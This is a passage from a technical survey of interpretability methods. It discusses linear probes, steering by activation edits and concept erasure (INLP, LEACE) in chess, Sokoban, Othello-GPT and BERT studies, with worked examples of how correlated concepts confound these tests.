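| Change to the position | Can Black take the queen? | Is White in check? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | |
| Queen to d4 | No | Yes | The queen's square and mobility |
| Remove the rook | No | No | Material, and the pin disappears |
| Put a black pawn on e6 | No | No | Pawn structure, and the pin disappears |

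Their broader point still holds, because every edit changes something besides the capture, so no single edited position isolates it. But a researcher can compare several edits. If the probe's score falls after all three, neither a change in material nor a new check can alone explain the drops.

Whether two concepts count as separable depends on the definition. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) follows Park and colleagues in calling concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined. "Black threatens the queen" and "White is in check" meet this definition, since a knight can attack the king and queen together. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead requires that changing one concept leave the distribution of the other unchanged. The same two concepts fail this requirement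 when the queen is pinned to the king, because moving the queen puts White in check. We can use the first definition to check whether the necessary test cases exist, and the second to check whether we can get them by changing one concept in a given position.

Some combinations don't exist at all. A queen pinned to its king is always under attack, so no position has a pinned queen that nobody attacks. Let J be "the queen is under attack" and K "the queen is pinned". The covariance of J and K is

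P(K) × (1 − P(J)),

which is zero only if K never occurs or J always does. Balancing therefore can't remove the correlation while both concepts vary. If the three possible combinations are equally common, the correlation is 0.5. But we can still test whether a probe for J detects only K, because queens are often under attack without being pinned. One kind of disagreement is enough for that.

If two concepts apply to exactly the same legal positions, no test on legal positions can separate them. For example, "Black is checkmated" and "Black is in check and has no legal move" describe the same function. If a concept is a function of the input, they are one concept, so it makes no sense to ask which one the layer represents. We can still ask how the network computes the answer, but we can't learn that from a probe's score.

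Stockfish's threat scores are a less obvious case, because the total T equals White's score W minus Black's score B. Any two of these scores determine the third, so if a layer linearly encodes two of them, a probe can decode all three perfectly. Even perfect probes therefore can't show which two the network computed first. The data can rule out a layer that encodes only T, because W varies when T stays the same. Whether the network's output depends on T or on W and B separately is a different question, which intervening inside the network might answer.

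A researcher could also try inputs that break the rules of chess. AlphaZero's input has separate grids for the pieces and for the right to castle, which a player loses once the king has moved. A researcher could therefore give the network a position with White's king on e4 and White's right to castle still marked. If the output of a probe for castling rights depended on the king's square and not on the mark, that would be evidence about where the probe's information came from. But AlphaZero's training included no such positions, so its activations there may differ from those in any legal game.

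## Can changing the activations show that a concept is used?

Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether its output changes as they would expect if it used the concept. They call this steering.

### Adding a probe's direction

To steer with a linear probe, a researcher adds a multiple of its weights w to the layer's activations,

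z′ = z + αw,

and lets the later layers run as usual. The probe's own output rises by α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a large enough α always makes the probe answer "yes". This follows from the algebra and is no evidence about the network. The evidence comes from the network's output. If the concept J is "the opponent's queen can be captured", a chess network that uses J should become more likely to capture on the queen's square.

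Any large change to the activations can alter the network's output, so researchers also add random vectors of the same length. In a layer with d activations, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with w, so it moves the probe's output about 4 per cent as far as w does when d is 512, and about 18 per cent when d is 32. If only w has the predicted effect, the size of the change cannot explain that effect.

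### Rerouting a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error and has no built-in model for trying out moves. The agent has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid.

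The researchers guessed that the agent plans with two concepts, both defined for each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". These values depend on the agent's later moves as well as the current board, so the researchers had to run each game to its end before they could label it.

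Each probe took as input the 32 activations at one square and had 160 weights. Most squares are labelled "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. A label's F1 combines two shares: how many of the probe's predictions of that label are correct, and how many of the label's true cases the probe finds. Macro F1 averages this over the five labels. The activation probes scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a lot but the activation probes very little, so the agent seems to store a square's future at the square itself.

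For the steering test, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In 25 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 25 they were for a box. Rotations and reflections turned each set into 200. The researchers added the "never" direction to squares on the short route at every step. They also added the direction for the first move of the long route until the agent had made that move. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the standard deviation over five sets of random directions.

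| Layer | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random directions almost never worked there. The evidence for the agent's path is weaker than the gap between success rates of 98.8% and 27.8% suggests. The five success rates for random directions have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of them is about 70% or higher. So at least one set of random directions sent the agent the long way round in most levels. The agent may avoid squares with abnormal activations, whatever the cause, and then almost any disturbance on the short route would make it take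 the long one.

The researchers did not edit the rest of the long route, though, so the agent still had to navigate it and finish the puzzle. In the examples they show, the probes also decoded a new plan after the edit, which is hard to explain if the edits only forced single moves.

Bush and colleagues also tested checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they measured the macro F1 of the probes in the last layer. They also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had to stand still for five steps first, since an agent that plans can use those steps to improve its plan. The two measures rose together, which they take as a sign that the agent plans with these concepts.

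This adds little to the steering result. Most things an agent learns improve over the first 50 million steps, so most pairs of measures would be correlated. The labels also come from the agent's own behaviour, whereas the AlphaZero study used fixed chess positions. An agent that wanders about early in training is harder to predict than a skilled one, so the probe's score could rise just because the agent's behaviour becomes more regular.

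### A similar agent and a more careful edit

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on an agent of the same design, but on difficult standard levels. They report that simply adding the probe's weights was not enough there. They made the smallest change to the activations h that brings the probe's output for the desired direction up to a target α:

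h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's weights for that direction. Suppose p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 1), so the output is 7. To reach 30, the formula adds 23/25 of p. If the output is already above 30, it adds nothing. Plain addition would raise the output by 25 in both cases. They also set the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero, so that the activations did not indicate two directions at once.

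The table compares how well each probe predicted its concept with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

| Probe | F1 | Intended effect, average | Intended effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

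The best case counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without pushing a box into an obvious dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent seemed to resist edits that would ruin the puzzle. But if each try had an independent 49.3 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87 per cent of the time. At 7.1 per cent per try, the figure would be 20 per cent. The best-case results are therefore roughly what extra tries alone would produce, so they don't support the explanation that the agent resists such edits.

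The agent's direction was fairly easy to decode, but steering with it rarely worked, possibly because the agent's movements are correlated with the boxes' movements. A box leaves a square only when the agent steps onto that square, so a plan for the boxes determines much of the agent's path. A probe could therefore decode the agent's direction from the box plan, even if the agent never uses a separate plan for its own path.

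Bush and colleagues got the opposite result for the agent's path, but their tests were very different. In their levels for the agent's path, the agent chose its route before pushing any box, so the box plan did not determine the route. They also edited many squares at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box or agent. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the remaining squares still contradict such an edit. When they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan. A weak effect may therefore come from an incomplete edit, so it doesn't show that the agent ignores the concept.

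### Black and white, or mine and yours

The Othello studies show how an intervention can succeed even when it targets the wrong one of two related concepts. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips every line of enemy discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves in 20 million random legal games. Its training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or any picture of the board. The model's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

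Li and colleagues trained probes to decode whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network (about 27 per cent). Small neural network probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player to move and the opponent. Linear probes for the new labels were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for the old ones.

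The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × s = 1. This is the same problem as the bishops on squares of opposite colour. If a layer encodes m and s but not their product, a linear probe can recognise empty squares but has to guess the colour of every disc. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so the probe should be right about 75 per cent of the time. A neural network probe can multiply m by s itself.

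Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board. They chose a disc, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe gave it the other colour, and repeated this in each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N highest-ranked moves, and counted each wrong move and each missing move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit, so the model clearly used whatever they had changed.

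The test could not show that "black" and "white" were the wrong concepts. In any one position, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is. Distinguishing the two pairs of concepts requires comparing Black's turns with White's. A fixed vector for "black" would have to work on both players' turns, but in this model its effect would reverse from one turn to the next. Nanda and colleagues added fixed vectors for "mine" and "yours" and got an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an edit. The average could not be that low if the vectors failed on one player's turns, unless nearly all the test positions had the same player to move. They describe the episode as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

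Later work has mostly confirmed that the network represents the board linearly. Many discs still have the colour they were played with, which is a known confounder, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the probes against a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc had ever been flipped. If the baseline's accuracy is F and the probe's is A, the paper reports (A − F)/(1 − F), the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves. For the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe achieved 92 per cent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrains seven kinds of language model on Othello and looks for the board without supervised probes. It presents the results as more direct evidence for the same conclusion.

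### When one edit is not enough

In Othello-GPT, editing a single layer has a limited effect. In one case shown by Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the model stopped correcting it only after further edits. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that the network undoes the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) distinguishes reading a board, for which one layer can be enough, from controlling it, which may take edits in several layers because the network builds and uses the board across many of them. However, *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that steering all eight layers at once may change more than intended.

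A successful edit also doesn't show that the network needed the concept for its original answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the model often identified the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still summarises the earlier research as showing that the model first updates the board and then finds the moves. Edits to the board also worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The model seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, and an edited board can override the others.

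### Steering J by moving K

Suppose that a layer encodes J in its first activation and a correlated concept K in its second, and that the network's output depends only on K. If the correlation is 0.8, the difference between the average activations with and without J points along (1, 0.8). Adding this vector raises J by 1 and K by 0.8, so the output rises by 0.8. A researcher testing only J would conclude that the network uses J. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length, which would do almost nothing in a large layer and so would seem to confirm this wrong conclusion.

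The weights of a perfect probe would avoid the error in this layer, because they are (1, 0). But a perfect probe's weights fail when the network writes the two concepts in overlapping directions. In the earlier example, J is written along a = (1, 0) and K along b = (1, 1). The perfect probe for J has weights (1, −1) and ignores K. These weights equal 2a − b, so adding them to the activations raises J by 2 and lowers K by 1, and an output that depends only on K will fall. K changes because the probe's weights differ from a, the pattern along which the network writes J.

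If labels for K are available, the edit can hold K fixed. The perfect probe for K in this layer has weights (0, 1). The smallest edit that raises the J probe's output by 1 and leaves the K probe's output alone is (1, 0), which is exactly a. The output then stays the same, and the researcher correctly concludes that the network does not use J. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses the general form of this edit, which is

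z* = z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b).

Each row of W is one probe's weights, b contains the probes' constants, s* lists the desired outputs, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that gives every probe its desired output at once. It can still alter concepts that aren't in the list.

Another check is to steer with K as well. In the first layer, raising K by 1 raises the output by 1. Steering with the J direction raises K by 0.8, which accounts for its whole effect on the output. If the output had risen by more than 0.8, K alone could not explain the increase.

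The Sokoban results do not rule out a confounder of this kind. A competent agent mostly takes short routes, so "the agent will step here" is correlated with "this square is on the shortest open route". If the probe's "never" direction partly represents "this way is blocked", adding it would also send the agent the long way round. In that case, the steering would have worked by changing the agent's representation of the maze, without changing any stored plan.

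*From Isolation to Entanglement* measures such side effects for four concepts in short sentences: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. It steers with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features. For each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", it takes the feature that correlates best with that value, sets the feature to five times its normal maximum, and measures the effects with probes on the final layer. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own concept divided by the total size of its effects on the other concepts.

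Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders, so the unintended effects together were larger than the intended one. But that total covers seven to nine other values. With eight of them and a selectivity of 0.5, each unintended effect averages a quarter of the intended one. That is still large for features that seemed well separated when the study measured only correlations.

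More correlation in the autoencoders' training data did not reliably make the side effects worse. When the study raised the correlation between two of the concept values from 0.1 to 0.9, selectivity rose in four of six comparisons. Side effects can therefore appear without much correlation in the data used to find the features. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the features did not interfere with each other, and each must affect several concepts by itself.

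Some of these effects may be legitimate. If later layers use the subject of a sentence to work out its sentiment, a perfect edit of the subject would also change the sentiment. Others may come from the measurement. If a final-layer probe for sentiment also gives weight to the subject, its output would change even when only the subject had changed.

### What feeds the probe and what feeds the output

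In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) test whether the parts of a network that produce a probe's score also produce the network's output. They use transcoders, which replace the nonlinear part of each layer with sparse features, to trace influence from layer to layer. For each prompt, they identify the features that contribute to the probe's score and those that contribute to the model's next word. They then remove the features found only in the first set, only in the second, or in both.

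One of their examples is a report that quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform...". The model may sensibly predict "removed", which is a harmless word, even though a toxicity probe can detect the quotation. The table gives results for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
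| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that feed only the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The last row makes it hard to accept Palit and colleagues' description of this as a clean separation between encoding a concept and producing the output. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the features that fed only the probe, and it changed the next word in 38 per cent of cases. For truthfulness, nearly all of the score depended on shared features. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that fed only the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on the probe's score.

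Part of the separation also comes from how the features were selected. A feature counts as feeding only the probe if it was not important for the next word in the other trace, so it is unsurprising that removing it leaves that word unchanged. The feature might still matter for later words, or shift the probabilities without changing the top choice. More usefully, the result shows that a large part of a probe's score can depend on features with no visible effect on the next word. This is direct evidence that decoding a concept at some point in the text does not mean the network is using it there. However, the tracing cannot identify which concept the probe detects. If the toxicity probe were really detecting insults, the same method would find the features that detect insults.

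### Activations the network never produces

Steering creates activations that no input has produced, and many researchers object that a network's response to these may have little to do with how it normally works. The studies above provide some evidence for this. Taufeeque and colleagues report that strong edits made their agent act at random, and a feature set to five times its maximum is outside its normal range.

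Correlated concepts make the objection harder to avoid. Suppose J and K are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation r. Their difference has a variance of 2(1 − r). At r = 0.8, a state with J = 1 and K = −1 has a difference 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. At r = 0.95, the difference is 6.3 standard deviations from the mean, and ordinary data practically never contain such a state. An edit must therefore change J and K together to stay within the normal range. Where rules tie the concepts together, as with the pinned queen, there may be no legal input that produces the desired combination.

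Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, worry that edits based on a trained probe may not match the directions that affect the model's predictions. They drop the probe and instead follow the gradient of the model's own output, raising the probability of one continuation and lowering that of another. They report more reliable edits on two collections of language tests. But the success of these edits doesn't show that the network uses the concept the researcher had in mind, because they are chosen to change the output and would do so either way.

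Another option is to replace the activations with more typical ones. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* trains a small network to predict the activations from the state of the game, then overwrites the real ones with its prediction for the desired state. As a control, it overwrites them with the average activations of the ten most similar game states in the training data. In Othello this control never worked, probably because even the closest stored boards differ from the target in too many squares. The average also may not be a set of activations that the network ever produces. Copying the activations from a single real input avoids that problem, but it also copies everything else about that input, including K.

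The best reply to the objection comes from Li and colleagues, who ran half of their edits on boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach and that never appeared in training. The model averaged only 0.06 errors on these boards, against 2.59 without an edit. Damage might stop a network from predicting the old moves, but it could hardly make the network predict almost exactly the legal moves of an impossible board. Rerouting the Sokoban agent is weaker evidence against the objection, because there are only two routes and a disturbance on one favours the other.

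Even the Othello result doesn't show that other networks respond as sensibly to unusual states. Whether an Othello move is legal depends on each disc along a line, and the model was trained on random games, which contain many different combinations of discs. A language model is trained on far fewer examples in which one of two closely correlated concepts appears without the other. If steering J alone has no effect in a language model, the network may not use J, or it may be unable to use J without K.

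## What does erasing a decoded concept show?

A researcher can also remove a concept from the activations instead of adding it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that if a network uses a concept for its task, it should get worse at the task once a probe can no longer decode the concept from the activations, and that if removal makes little difference, the concept contributes little to the task.

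The argument works only if the procedure removes the concept and nothing else, so Elazar and colleagues add two controls. First, they remove the same number of random directions to check whether this does as much damage. Second, they give the true concept labels back to the network and retrain the later layers. If performance recovers, they take this as evidence that losing the concept is enough to explain the damage.

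### Removing one direction after another

They remove concepts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. For a yes/no concept, INLP works as follows.

1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept to the activations z, and call its weights w.
2. Replace every z with z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w. Then w·z′ is 0 for every input, so this classifier has nothing left to read.
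3. Fit a new classifier to z′ and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Continue until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common label.

One round of erasure is rarely enough to remove a concept, because several directions can each carry part of it. A linear classifier for a concept with k labels has k weight vectors, so each round can remove k directions. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at labelling words as male-biased or female-biased from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network still reached 85 per cent, so the concept had been erased only for linear classifiers.

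Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the last layer of BERT and then had the model predict each word of a sentence. The words were included in the input, so BERT was right 94 per cent of the time before any erasure.

| Concept | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% |
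| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

The best evidence that a decodable concept can be unimportant for the task comes from phrase boundaries. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, but erasing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in an earlier layer. When they hid the words, erasing the ends of phrases had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3.

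They also report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance (0.085), but this is weak evidence. With only six concepts, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy also overstates how well the probe for names does, because 86 per cent of words have the same label. If we rank the concepts by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77.

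Across the table, the more directions INLP removed, the more accuracy fell, without exception. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

### What a tilted probe removes

INLP removes whatever its probes detect, and a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature is enough. Kumar and colleagues analyze a layer with separate activations for the concept and the main task. They prove that if the probe uses both groups of activations, the first projection mixes them, so each group then depends on both the concept and the task, and later projections cannot undo this. If the probe uses only the task's activations, the projection damages those and leaves the concept's unchanged. Each projection along a new direction also shrinks the activations, so enough projections can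 destroy all the information in them.

In the earlier example with four inputs, the first coordinate is the concept's feature, the second is the main task's feature, and the maximum-margin probe for the concept points along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each, so each new coordinate mixes the two features.

| Input | Concept | Main task | After the projection |
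|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | yes | no | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | no | no | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | no | yes | (−2, 2) |

A main-task classifier that reads only the second coordinate never used the concept, but it can no longer determine the answer in half the cases. Retraining it would not help, because two inputs with opposite answers are now at the same point. The concept can still be read from the other two inputs. Another round of INLP would remove the direction (1, −1) and leave nothing. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude that the classifier had used the concept, although setting the first coordinate to zero would have erased the concept without reducing accuracy on the task.

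Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in their text classifiers that did not rely on the concept, so removing it correctly should have changed nothing. They ran INLP at several values of κ, the fraction of cases in which the concept and task labels agree. On synthetic sentences, accuracy at detecting number words eventually fell to chance (50 per cent) at every κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, with negation as the concept, accuracy fell to chance at every κ except 0.5. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

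Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic sentences at κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on sentence length, the concept it was supposed to remove. Changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the removal.

INLP's stopping rule makes the damage worse. As long as a correlated task feature is readable, a probe can predict the concept better than chance, so INLP continues until it has removed that feature too. The random control would probably not reveal this, because removing a few random directions from a large layer barely affects the task's features.

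### Erasing with the smallest change

Later methods replace the many trained probes with a single calculation from averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For gender in word vectors, one projection made the concept about as hard to decode linearly as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

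Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased, meaning no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant answer, if and only if the average activations are the same for every label. This condition is equivalent to every activation having zero covariance with the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss on the inputs with one label is at least its loss at their average activations. If all the labels share that average, the classifier can do no better than a constant answer.

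Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest mean squared change among all edits that multiply the activations by a fixed matrix and add a constant. For a yes/no concept it comes to

z′ = z − a · [w·(z − z̄)] / (w·a),

where z̄ is the average of the activations, w the weights of the least-squares probe, and a the activation pattern, that is, the covariance of each activation with the concept. LEACE reads the concept with the weights but subtracts it along the pattern.

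On the four inputs, the least-squares weights also point along (1, 1), but the pattern points along (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts x + y from the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The inputs move to (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each of the two distinct points has one input with the concept and one without. This removes the concept and leaves the main task intact. The probe is as tilted as before, but this does no harm because LEACE doesn't subtract along the weights.

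LEACE and INLP give very different results in real networks. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. With LEACE, the damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 11, although probes decode part of speech best in earlier layers. With INLP, the damage had been greatest at layer 6.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the original BERT experiments. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly, which was 94.1 before erasure.

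| Concept | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three concepts, erasing random directions did more damage than INLP, so we can't learn anything about those concepts from the INLP results. LEACE and mean projection did more damage than random directions every time, but their effects were much smaller. Erasing broad part of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

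Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that accuracy is lower with LEACE and mean projection because the concept is missing, partly because accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent when they gave the model the concept labels. The recovery is weak evidence for this, because adding the labels required a change to BERT's output layers that by itself reduced accuracy to around 1 per cent or less, and retraining repaired that damage too. Retraining without the labels would show how much of the recovery is due to the labels.

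It is also unclear whether accuracy fell because grammatical information was removed. Erasing broad part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points but did not affect accuracy on verbs. English has few determiners, so "this is a determiner" is close to "this is the word *the*", and the erasure may have removed information about which word it was.

Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier ones had already changed. The prediction error of LLaMA-13B rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.66. They call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. But the error of Pythia-6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word or word piece. Losing part of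 speech cannot do more damage than losing all context, so some of the error must have another cause, perhaps that erasure produced activations the later layers cannot process.

### What a perfect eraser takes from a correlated concept

LEACE did no harm on the four inputs because the concept and the task were uncorrelated. When J and K have a nonzero correlation r, every eraser that meets the linear guarantee for J must damage K. If both have variance 1, an activation equal to K has covariance r with J, so the eraser must change it. After erasure, any weighted sum of the activations is uncorrelated with J, so its squared correlation with K is at most 1 − r². At r = 0.8, a linear probe for K can therefore reach an R² of at most 0.36.

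Erasing J does the most damage to K when the layer doesn't represent J at all. If the layer encodes only K, it covaries with J only through K, so erasing J removes all linear information about K, even if J and K are only weakly correlated. A network that used K would then fail, and a researcher would conclude that it had used J, which it never represented.

The 1,000 chess positions show how the controls can fail to reveal this error. J again stands for a capturable queen and K for a queen on the capturing player's half of the board, each 1 when true and −1 when false. Suppose one activation equals J and a second equals K plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network has to report K and uses only the sign of the second activation. LEACE subtracts 0.8J from the second activation.

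| Positions | Number | K's activation before, on average | After erasing J |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and K both true | 450 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Only J true | 50 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Only K true | 50 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Neither true | 450 | −1 | −0.2 |

Erasing J lowers the network's accuracy from 98 to 69 per cent, although the network never used J. Both controls support the wrong conclusion that it did. Removing one random direction from a large layer would barely lower accuracy, and once the researcher gives J back, the retrained layers can add 0.8J and restore accuracy to 98 per cent.

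The table also shows that the activation still carries information about J. Among positions with the same K, the activation is now lower whenever J is true, which was not the case before the erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable when a yes/no concept and a yes/no task label are correlated. No set of activations can hide the concept from linear probes both overall and within each task group unless it also loses its linear information about the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that after INLP hid gender in the data as a whole, it might still be readable within a group such as nurses.

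He and colleagues measured how much erasing one concept impairs detection of a correlated one, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE had erased the tube from a medical image network's activations, a new linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.731, down from 0.907. As expected from the correlation, the AUROC fell most, from 0.95 to 0.61, for telling a collapsed lung with a tube from an image with neither. For a collapsed lung without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

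Their alternative removes the covariance with the concept separately within each task group, but applies the same edit to every image. This kept the AUROC for collapsed lungs at 0.865, so about three quarters of the original loss came from the correlation between tube and diagnosis. The method needs enough examples of every combination of concept and task group, and here it had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly correlated, its average advantage over LEACE was small and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

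### Interpreting a drop, or no drop

If erasing J does more damage than erasing random directions, the later layers probably depend on something that was correlated with J in the data used to fit the eraser. To test whether that something is K, a researcher can erase J only within groups that share the same K. In the chess example, this leaves K's activation unchanged and accuracy stays at 98 per cent, which correctly indicates that the network does not use J. If accuracy still drops, K cannot fully explain the drop, but an unlabelled confounder still could. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running the eraser on a network known not to use the concept. If that network also gets worse, a drop in the network under study is only weak evidence that it uses the concept.

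The absence of a drop is often stronger evidence, because erasing J also removes part of everything correlated with it. If the output stays the same, the later layers probably don't depend on J or a close correlate in linear form. The network may still have used J in an earlier layer. A network can also give the same top answer with different probabilities, so Elazar and colleagues compared BERT's full set of word probabilities before and after erasure. Erasing phrase boundaries changed these probabilities no more than erasing random directions did.

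More seriously, LEACE can leave nonlinear information about a concept intact. On CelebA, linear probes trained after LEACE had an AUROC of at most about 0.55 on new images, but small neural networks still reached 0.86 to 0.90. When a researcher erases a concept from a middle layer, later layers may still use it because they are nonlinear too.
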